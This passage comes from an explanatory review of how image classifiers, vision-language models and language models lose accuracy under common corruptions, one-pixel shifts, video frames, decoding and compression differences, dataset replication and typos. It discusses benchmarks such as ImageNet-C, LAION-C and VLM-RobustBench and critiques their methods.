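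Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 corrupted versions. Some corruptions also vary within a level. For example, each foggy image has its own randomly generated fog. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image from the Gaussian noise set also contains a little compression damage. Researchers are asked not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar ones. They can use four extra corruptions, one for each group, for experiments. The whole set also comes in smaller versions, such as CIFAR-10-C.

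ImageNet-C leaves out some common changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* points out that it includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but doesn't shift images, rotate them or hide parts of objects.

In the first results, ResNet-50 improved on the older AlexNet less on corrupted images than on clean ones. It made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images, but 77% as many on corrupted images, averaged over the 15 types. It improved least on frosted glass (89% as many errors) and elastic distortion (85%). Both corruptions move pixels around locally, and both also cause trouble for much newer models, as described below. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between AlexNet and ResNet in reducing the accuracy lost to corruption.

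### Training on one kind of noise and meeting another

In 2018, training on corrupted images protected networks only against the corruption used in training. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with networks on twelve kinds of image distortion and then trained new networks on some of the distortions.

The researchers grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, because people find it hard to choose among 1,000 labels. A participant saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that limited further visual processing, and then clicked on a category. Most experiments had five or six participants, and the experiments produced 82,880 answers in total. For each network, they added up its confidences over all the ImageNet labels in each category and took the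 category with the highest total as its answer.

People and the three tested networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) did about equally well on pictures without colour. People were slightly better with low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, the networks also became strongly biased towards certain categories. Under heavy noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost everything "bottle", while people continued to use all 16 categories about equally. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier version of this research, suggests that people see noise as a layer in front of the picture, whereas networks may treat it as part of the object's texture. This conjecture would fit ResNet-152's bias towards "bottle".

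In the second experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single distortion. Each network beat the human participants by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes made performance worse.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise classified pictures with uniform noise at about the level of chance, which is 6.25% for 16 categories, and a network trained on uniform noise did about as badly on salt-and-pepper noise. Networks trained on a mixture of eight conditions handled all eight well, but when the mixture left out one of the two noises, accuracy on that noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with above 70% for a network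 trained on it.

The evidence about humans in this comparison is weaker than the rest. Geirhos and colleagues measured people's accuracy with uniform noise but not with salt-and-pepper noise, and they based their claim that people would find the two about equally hard on informal viewing. The images with uniform noise also had lower contrast and no colour, so the two conditions differed in more than the type of noise.

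Still, the failure is hard to explain with a single weighted sum. If two kinds of noise are independent from pixel to pixel and have the same average and spread, they shift a sum over thousands of pixels in nearly the same way. But a convolutional network first combines small groups of neighbouring pixels, where a few black and white dots look quite different from general graininess, so it can probably learn to filter out one pattern without learning anything useful about the other.

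Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a similar finding from a 2016 study by Vasiljevic and colleagues, in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to others. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reuses the human trials and analyses them together with networks trained on single distortions and on mixtures of them.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

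Some training methods help with some corruptions and hurt with others. Adversarial training, for example, makes CIFAR-10 networks more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but it lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains much of this pattern in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image.

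The Fourier transform breaks an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon. High frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur. Most of a natural photograph's strength is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has the same strength at every frequency, so it has much more fine detail than a photograph. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter low ones.

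Protecting a network against noise can make it perform worse on foggy images. If four neighbouring pixels each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.05. But if fog brightens all four pixels by 0.1, the average also rises by 0.1. A network that relies on such averages is less sensitive to noise, but it depends more on the part of the image that fog changes.

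Networks can classify images using either low or high frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 30% on images with only low frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% on images with only high frequencies, which were nearly invisible to people. This supports the claim of Ilyas and colleagues that faint patterns can predict labels, and it helps explain why an ordinary classifier would use details that noise easily destroys.

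Yin and colleagues then added waves of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 test images, always with the same L2 length, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. A normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noisy images or adversarial examples were much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. When the researchers added random noise filtered to a narrow band of low frequencies, the normally trained network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. On ImageNet, some perturbations built from these waves caused error rates above 90% while leaving the pictures recognizable, even though the researchers had not searched for a separate perturbation for each image.

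In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues changed the input instead of the training, by putting a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies. The network then did better on noise and blur but worse on fog and changes in contrast. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across trained networks, because the filter directly controls which frequencies a network can use.

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by making "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as real fog at every frequency. Training on it made accuracy on the fog corruption worse at every severity:

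| Severity of fog, CIFAR-10-C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, as intended, but not to fog. This is probably because real fog has a structure that random noise lacks, including a general loss of contrast, and the average strength at each frequency does not capture that structure. Frequency therefore helps explain which corruptions a network handles worse after a given training method, but it does not reliably predict whether training on one corruption will help with another. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to also depend on its dataset, architecture and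 training method.

### Unfamiliar corruptions for models trained on the web

ImageNet-C tests unfamiliar corruptions only if the classifier's training images did not contain them. That was a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet alone, but many recent models are trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such dataset, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model was trained on similar images.

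They built a replacement from six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the picture and its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
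- Stickers pastes patches of other images on top.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

LAION-C contains about 131,000 images, made by distorting 273 photographs in each of 16 categories at five levels of intensity. The accuracy of nine models trained on a LAION dataset of about two billion images had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on older test sets. Many of the 58 vision models in the full comparison plateaued on ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C. The new distortions were also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024.

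LAION-C's designers deliberately made the highest intensity so hard that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess, so low scores alone do not show that the distortions are unfamiliar. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of images, provides more useful evidence. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but only a model trained on web pictures without the corrupted ones could show how much of the success on ImageNet-C comes from training on similar corruptions.

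Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with people. In their experiment, 19 students classified 11,400 distorted images, with a bonus for good performance. They could look at each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the 2018 study. Even so, the best models matched or outperformed the best participants. The human advantage that Geirhos and colleagues found on unfamiliar distortions no longer holds for the strongest models, at least on these six distortions. But the new study did not repeat their training experiment, so it doesn't show whether a modern network trained on one kind of noise would still fail on another.

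### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. On multiple-choice questions it works much like a classifier, since it picks one option from a fixed list. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with openly available weights. Its 133 settings consisted of 42 corruptions, each at low, medium and high severity, and seven simple changes without severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down.

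The clearest results come from 869 questions in MMBench, a test that depends strongly on the image. Nine of the models answered without writing out their reasoning first. The table shows how many percentage points each lost under three of the most harmful settings. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Upsampling, high | Elastic distortion, high | Glass blur, low |
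|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 | 25.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 30.2 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 | 23.2 | 5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.6 | 25.3 | 10.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 31.6 | 28.8 | 9.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 29.4 | 24.7 | 9.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 33.1 | 23.9 | 7.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 | 25.6 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 32.1 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

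Upsampling, which enlarges the image and fills in new pixels between the old ones, lowered scores the most for every model. The strongest upsampling lowered scores about two thirds as much as removing the image completely, which lowered them by 46.7 points on average. Heavy JPEG compression lowered scores by only 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. Larger models were not consistently more robust, and written reasoning did not help with upsampling. The "thinking" versions of the two smaller Qwen models lost 29.5 and 30.8 points to it.

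Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are more fragile when pixels move than when colours or brightness change. They suggest, without testing it, that the cause is the vision transformer inside most of the models, which cuts the image into patches and may fail to recognise a patch whose contents have shifted. Upsampling is an odd example, because enlarging a picture does not by itself remove detail, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the new pixels from that of any cropping or resizing that follows. Noise still does harm too. The strongest shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the InternVL models' scores by 12.4, compared with about 5 for the Qwen models.

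Some of the simple changes may alter the correct answer. Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. After such a change, a question about what is on the left, what colour something is or what a sign says can have a different answer or none. These losses are therefore weaker evidence of fragility than those from blur or noise.

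### Does severity predict the harm?

VLM-RobustBench seems to show that the severity of a corruption poorly predicts how much it lowers a model's score. Glass blur at its lowest level reduced scores by 8.1 points on average, more than most other corruptions did at their highest level. On MMBench, the loss did not rise steadily with severity in 30% of the combinations of model and corruption. The share was 56% on MMMU-Pro, a harder test that relies less on the images.

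Saxena and colleagues chose the levels themselves by changing settings such as blur width and noise strength, without asking people to rate how bad the pictures looked. The results therefore show how well those settings predict harm, but not how well human ratings would. LAION-C comes closer because it measured how accurately people classified the distorted pictures, though accuracy is not a rating of severity.

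A higher severity setting does not always cause a larger loss. With glass blur, the InternVL models lost an average of 9.8 points at low severity but 7.1 at high severity. The only setting that changed was the strength of the blur. Glass blur usually also swaps nearby pixels, and a stronger blur would smooth over the scrambled ones. If that happened here, the high-severity images may have been easier for the models because they contained less misleading fine detail, as the work on frequencies would suggest.

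Higher severity does more harm on average. Of the 378 combinations of model and corruption at each level, 2 lost more than 10 points on MMBench at low severity, 9 at medium and 38 at high. Many of the reversals may be too small to matter. At low severity, 304 combinations lost no more than one point, or fewer than nine of 869 questions, so a few different answers could change their order. A higher setting of the same corruption usually does more harm, but "low" and "high" are not comparable between corruptions.

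### Compressed models

Phones and robots often run compressed models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller 16-bit model. To separate the effects of compression and size on sensitivity to blur, Erol also ran 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. All four models answered the same 100 questions with clear images and again with moderate Gaussian blur applied to those images.

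| Model | Clear images | Blurred images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16-bit | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16-bit | 81% | 77% | 4 |
| SmolVLM2-500M, 16-bit | 100% | 97% | 3 |

Erol takes the first two rows as a sign that compression makes a model somewhat more sensitive to blur, but the choice of questions could produce the same result. The test used only questions that the 4-bit model and SmolVLM2 had already answered correctly, so their scores could only fall. The 16-bit model started at 97% and could gain or lose answers. Both versions of the 7B model scored 97% on the blurred images. The 95% interval for the 4-bit model's loss is also wide, running from 0 to 7 points.

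Erol also cites work on CLIP by Bouguerra and colleagues, which found that the effect of compression on robustness depended on the training data and the compression method. A test of 100 questions with one kind of blur cannot establish how compression affects the robustness of vision-language models, and it does not cover upsampling and elastic distortion, which did the most damage to the uncompressed models.

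## Failures from one-pixel shifts, successive video frames and re-encoded files

Even without added noise or blur, a classifier can also change its answer when the picture moves by one pixel, comes from the next frame of a video, or passes through a different program before reaching the network. The effect of one-pixel shifts is especially surprising because the designers of convolutional networks meant to make such shifts harmless.

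### Why a one-pixel shift matters

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. If the image moves by one pixel, each filter's output moves by one pixel too, and the average of that output over the whole image stays the same. But most networks shrink their layers to save computation, usually by keeping only every second value in each direction. This step is called subsampling.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows the effect on a row of eight numbers. Max-pooling, a common layer, takes the larger of each pair of neighbouring values and then keeps every second result. The lower half of the table adds a slight blur between these two steps, replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Throughout the table, the row wraps around, so the last value is next to the first.

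| Step | Original row | Row moved one place left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of each neighbouring pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every second value, after a blur | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |
| Average, after a blur | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without the blur, the shift doubles the average, because the zeros fall on the positions that the layer discards. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the remaining values to represent appears as a false, coarser pattern. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to spin backwards. According to the sampling theorem, a row of samples can represent a wave only if it has at least two samples per cycle, so engineers normally blur a signal before they subsample it, but most convolutional networks omit this step.

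The problem grows with each subsampling layer. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, calculate that the InceptionResNetV2 network keeps only one position in 60 in each direction. Its design therefore guarantees the same output for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

### How often the label changes

Azulay and Weiss tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, as is usual in training, then cut a second square shifted diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and shifted the photograph by one pixel. The table shows how often the label changed. Keras and PyTorch are software packages, each with its own trained versions of these networks.

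| Network | Ordinary crop | Small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Nobody searched for a harmful shift, as an attacker would. The figures include changes from one wrong label to another, so they overstate the number of new errors. But not all the changes came from near-ties between two labels. For the PyTorch ResNet50, confidence in the original top label moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points in the black-background test.

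These networks had trained on randomly placed crops, which should have taught them to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks learned this only for pictures like those in the training set. ImageNet photographs are strongly biased in how they frame their subjects. Almost every Tibetan terrier, for example, appears in a centred close-up of its face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of a test picture that closely resembled its ten nearest training images, but it changed the labels of the least typical pictures nearly 30% of the time, even with ordinary crops. Unusual pictures probably also have smaller margins, so any disturbance would change their labels more often. Azulay and Weiss found that another network's confidence also predicted the sensitivity to shifts, though apparently less well than similarity to the training images did.

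Adding a blur helps only partly. Zhang measured how often a network gives two randomly shifted copies of an ImageNet photograph the same label. For ResNet50, blurring raised this rate from 89.2% to 91.3% and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on small pictures with black backgrounds, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels.

They attribute the remaining sensitivity to the neurons that come after the blur. Suppose a row contains a single 1, in the fourth of seven places, and a wider blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 spreads it out. Keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0. If the 1 starts in the third place instead, the result is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, as the blur is meant to ensure, but a neuron that responds only to values above 5 will respond only to the second row. Ordinary ReLU neurons can behave like this, depending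 on the constants they learn.

A network that never subsamples avoids the problem completely. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10 that was exactly insensitive to shifts and about as accurate (roughly 80%) as a similar network with subsampling. On large photographs, this takes far more computation, by Zhang's estimate up to 256 times as much in the later layers of a VGG network. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, propose a method that needs less computation. It subsamples by choosing which values to keep according to the image instead of always keeping the same positions. They report that the network gives the same label under every shift, with no loss of accuracy. However, when a camera moves slightly, the image also loses pixels at one edge and gains new ones at the other, and no method of subsampling can undo that.

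All of these experiments used convolutional networks. A vision transformer also subsamples the image, because it turns each patch, often 16 pixels wide, into a single unit. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, so transformers are probably somewhat sensitive to shifts too, but these experiments do not show how often their labels would change.

### Successive frames of a video

Nearby video frames are nearly identical pictures that nobody has edited. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one random frame from each of several thousand videos, along with up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way).

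Neighbouring frames can differ a lot if the camera or the object moves quickly, so four trained annotators checked 71,660 pairs of frames. They saw one pair at a time, because people watching a sequence can miss large changes. They rejected pairs with significant motion, a change in background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that was visible in only one frame. They then reviewed all the rejected and doubtful pairs together and kept only those that a majority considered similar. About 81% of the pairs passed, which left 3,139 sets of similar frames from ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB.

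A set counts as correct only if the classifier labels every similar frame in it correctly. Robust accuracy uses the same worst-case rule, but applies it to all perturbations within a size limit instead of about 20 real frames.

| Network | ImageNet-Vid, original frame | ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | YouTube-BB, original frame | YouTube-BB, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
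| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |

Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on YouTube-BB. The YouTube-BB figure seems too low, since most of the networks in their full list lost 13 points or more there. Training on video frames made the networks much more accurate, but the drop on ImageNet-Vid stayed almost the same.

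A drop of this size can occur even if a typical neighbouring frame is not much harder. If a classifier had an independent 1% chance of error on each of 20 frames, it would get at least one wrong in 18% of sets. Real errors are not independent, but the worst-case rule still magnifies occasional failures. A study by Gu and colleagues, which used a less strict measure and had no human review, found a loss of only about 3%. The worst-case figure matters more for a car that brakes in response to a single frame than for a photo album.

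Obvious differences between frames explain little of the drop. Removing the pairs that human reviewers rejected reduced ResNet-152's drop by less than two points on each dataset. Damage from video compression is harder to rule out. Shankar and colleagues saw no substantial improvement from training networks on noise, blur or JPEG compression. This is weak evidence that compression did not cause the drop, because Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on one distortion often fails to protect against another.

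### Decoders, resizing and number formats

Even an unchanged file can produce different inputs. A JPEG file stores the strengths of wave patterns, which a program called a decoder turns back into pixels. Some decoders use faster approximations than others, so their pixel values differ slightly. The picture must then be resized to fit the network, and resizing methods differ too. At a point halfway between pixels with values of 100 and 200, one method copies one of them and gives 100 or 200, while another averages them and gives 150.

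*SysNoise* (2023) measured how a network's accuracy changes when the decoder, resizing method or number format differs from the one used in training. It also tested a colour conversion common in video hardware. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, but many devices use 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. The table shows the accuracy lost on ImageNet, in percentage points. The resizing column gives the average over several methods, with the worst in brackets.

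| Network | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resizing | Colour | 16-bit | 8-bit | All changes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet (for very small devices) | 63.4% | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 9.97 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.1% | 1.39 | 1.48 (2.43) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 5.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 3.95 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 84.6% | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 | −0.01 | 1.12 | 2.89 |
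| Swin-Base (transformer) | 83.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 3.59 |

For ResNet-50, the combined figure also includes the effect of a difference in how max-pooling treats the edge of the image, which alone caused a drop of 1.24 points. The transformers were relatively robust to new decoders and resizing methods, but the colour conversion hurt them more than it hurt the convolutional networks.

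Switching the library used to resize images can change a classifier's score even if the resizing method has the same name. A ResNet-50 trained with the Pillow library's "bilinear" resizing scored 76.6% when tested with the same resizing and 75.3% when tested with OpenCV's "bilinear" resizing. With Pillow's nearest-pixel method, it scored 72.2%. That method discards pixels without blurring first, so aliasing can occur before the image reaches the network. Choosing a resizing method at random during training brought the scores for all six tested methods to between 75.8% and 76.4%.

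Accuracy can move by less than the share of labels that changed, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones offset each other. If a new decoder turned 2% of the answers from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by one point although at least 3% of the labels had changed. *SysNoise* reports only net accuracy, so its figures are a lower limit on how often these changes alter a label. ResNet-50 lost 0.00 points with 16-bit numbers, for example, but some of its labels may still have changed.

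### Does compression bring an image closer to an error?

Messaging services and social networks often recompress pictures. JPEG compression rounds the strengths of the wave patterns, and this rounding can remove a small difference or enlarge it. If the compression rounds to the nearest 10, strengths of 11 and 13 both become 10, so the difference of 2 disappears. Strengths of 14 and 16 become 10 and 20, so the difference grows from 2 to 10.

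In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) varied each of 100 correctly classified images along two directions, the gradient of the loss and a random direction at right angles to it. They compressed the image at every point of the resulting 61 by 61 grid and recorded its label and margin. As compression became stronger, a smaller share of the points kept the correct label and the average margin fell.

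This supports the idea that compression tends to reduce how far an input can change before the classifier gets it wrong, at least in the directions Evans and colleagues tested. Their mathematical argument adds little. It limits how fast the scores can change, which gives a distance within which no error can occur. That distance is a lower bound on how far away the nearest error is, but they present it as an upper bound.

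Strong compression also causes errors without any attack. At a JPEG quality setting of 25, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.1% to 66.3%, and a large vision transformer's fell from 78.8% to 68.7%. The vision-language models in *VLM-RobustBench* lost much less accuracy under heavy JPEG compression, perhaps because they chose among a few answers instead of 1,000 labels.

Evans and colleagues also claim that attacks do more harm if they start from a compressed image. With the same L∞ budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-100, PGD reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 28.5% on ordinary images and 22.1% on compressed ones. Some of that gap must come from errors that compression causes without any attack. By default, the other comparisons used a budget of 0.02 and ten steps for compressed images, but about 0.008 and five steps for ordinary ones. The results also contain inconsistencies. For example,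 the same accuracy of 10.03% under the gradient sign method appears once for a budget of 0.03 and once for 0.06. The claim therefore needs a more careful test.

Compressing an image after an attack can restore some of the lost accuracy, because rounding removes part of the perturbation. In one CIFAR-100 test, this raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%.

### A test set rebuilt by the same recipe

New pictures can also be collected under nearly the same conditions as the originals. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

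Every classifier did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where ResNet-152 went from 78.3% to 67.0%. Chance could account for only about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Years of tuning models to the old test images does not seem to explain the drop, since the newest models should then have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the more accurate models tended to lose less.

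Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to how the images were chosen. Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new images by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image fits its label. Only about ten workers rated each image, so this measurement was noisy. Most candidates from Flickr fit their labels less well than the ImageNet images did, so a candidate with a high selection frequency was often a poorer fit that had been rated highly by chance.

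As an analogy, suppose we want to match fair coins to rigged ones that always land heads, so we flip each fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time. The two groups now have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the original measurements the new images had scored slightly higher. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. Most of the drop therefore came from images that people also found harder to match to their labels. This makes the drop weaker evidence of fragile classifiers than the video results, where people had checked that the frames looked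 alike.

### Nearly identical networks

Retraining a network with a different random seed can change the label it gives to exactly the same input. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Such models can behave very differently in use.

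Two equally accurate networks can still disagree on many images. Networks that are each right on 76% of images could give the same answer every time, or disagree on as many as 48% of images if they never erred on the same one. They can also differ in how easy they are to fool, as the equally accurate rules a and a + 10b do.

In Azulay and Weiss's experiments with ordinary crops, a one-pixel shift changed 6.1% of the labels from the PyTorch version of ResNet50 and 14% of those from the Keras version, although the two have the same basic design. The two versions were probably trained with different settings as well as different seeds, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference a seed alone would cause.

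## Small changes to text and prompts

The smallest change to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character, whereas a pixel value can change by as little as 1/255. Researchers therefore treat two texts as close if they differ in only a few characters, mean the same thing, or contain the same words in a slightly different layout.

These standards can conflict. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its robustness tests with the sentence "everyone loves dogs". Changing it to "no one loves dogs" takes five single-character edits and reverses the meaning, while changing it to "dogs are loved by everyone" takes at least seven and preserves the meaning. A limit on the number of edited characters therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

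Because text edits change whole characters, a tester can try every single-letter replacement in a short message and calculate robust accuracy exactly. A message of 100 lower-case letters has only 2,500 variants with one letter replaced by another, but about 3.1 million with two replaced.

### From one typo to several new inputs

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. In the smallest Llama 2 model, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

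Most tokenisers give common strings a single token and split rarer ones (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but the tokeniser may split the misspelling "asssembly" into "ass" and "sembly". The extra letter then replaces the vector for "assembly" with two different ones and moves every later token along by one position. The new vectors need not resemble the old one, and "sembly" is so rare that the model has had little chance to learn what it means.

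A capital letter or a space before a word can also change its tokens, as Rabe and Clymo (2026) point out in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on a screen, but a tokeniser treats them as different characters. Swapping one for the other is probably the closest equivalent in text to the altered panda.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, which native speakers had altered in realistic ways. Two unusual tokenisers, TokenMonster and ByT5, were substantially more robust than the standard ones. ByT5 cuts text into bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, so a typo leaves the rest of the word's units unchanged. Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which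 came to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2, so ByT5's model did not have the advantage of more training text.

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) isolates the effect of the tokens by keeping the text the same and splitting it in unusual ways, such as into single characters. Models trained only to continue text failed to produce coherent output, but versions with further training on instructions performed well despite the unfamiliar tokens.

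In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), varying how text was split into tokens during training raised a very small model's accuracy on questions with keyboard typos from 29% to 41%, but lowered it on questions with contractions from 59% to 41%. These scores are consistent with sets of 41 questions, in which case the differences would be only five and seven questions.

### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

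Larger language models usually handle typos better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos into between 1 and 16 tokens of each question, and the larger models lost less accuracy. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly without typos, so its accuracy could not rise. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that in earlier tests GPT-4 was almost as resistant to misspellings as humans are.

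Some small edits may harm classifiers more than typos do. Otmakhova and colleagues compared typos with changes in wording, sentence structure and style. The four classification tasks were judging sentiment, finding contradictions in dialogue, identifying names, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. GPT-4o wrote about 100 altered texts for each kind of change in each task. Human annotators rejected unnatural or ambiguous texts and labelled the rest without seeing the original labels.

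The models tested included small models trained for each task (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B), and models that reason before they answer (GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). The general-purpose models were more robust than the small ones but still failed on many changes. Fluent rewording, such as a casual style or a different sentence structure, did more harm overall than swapped letters or added punctuation. Larger models coped better only with surface changes such as spelling, and the reasoning models were sometimes less robust than the others.

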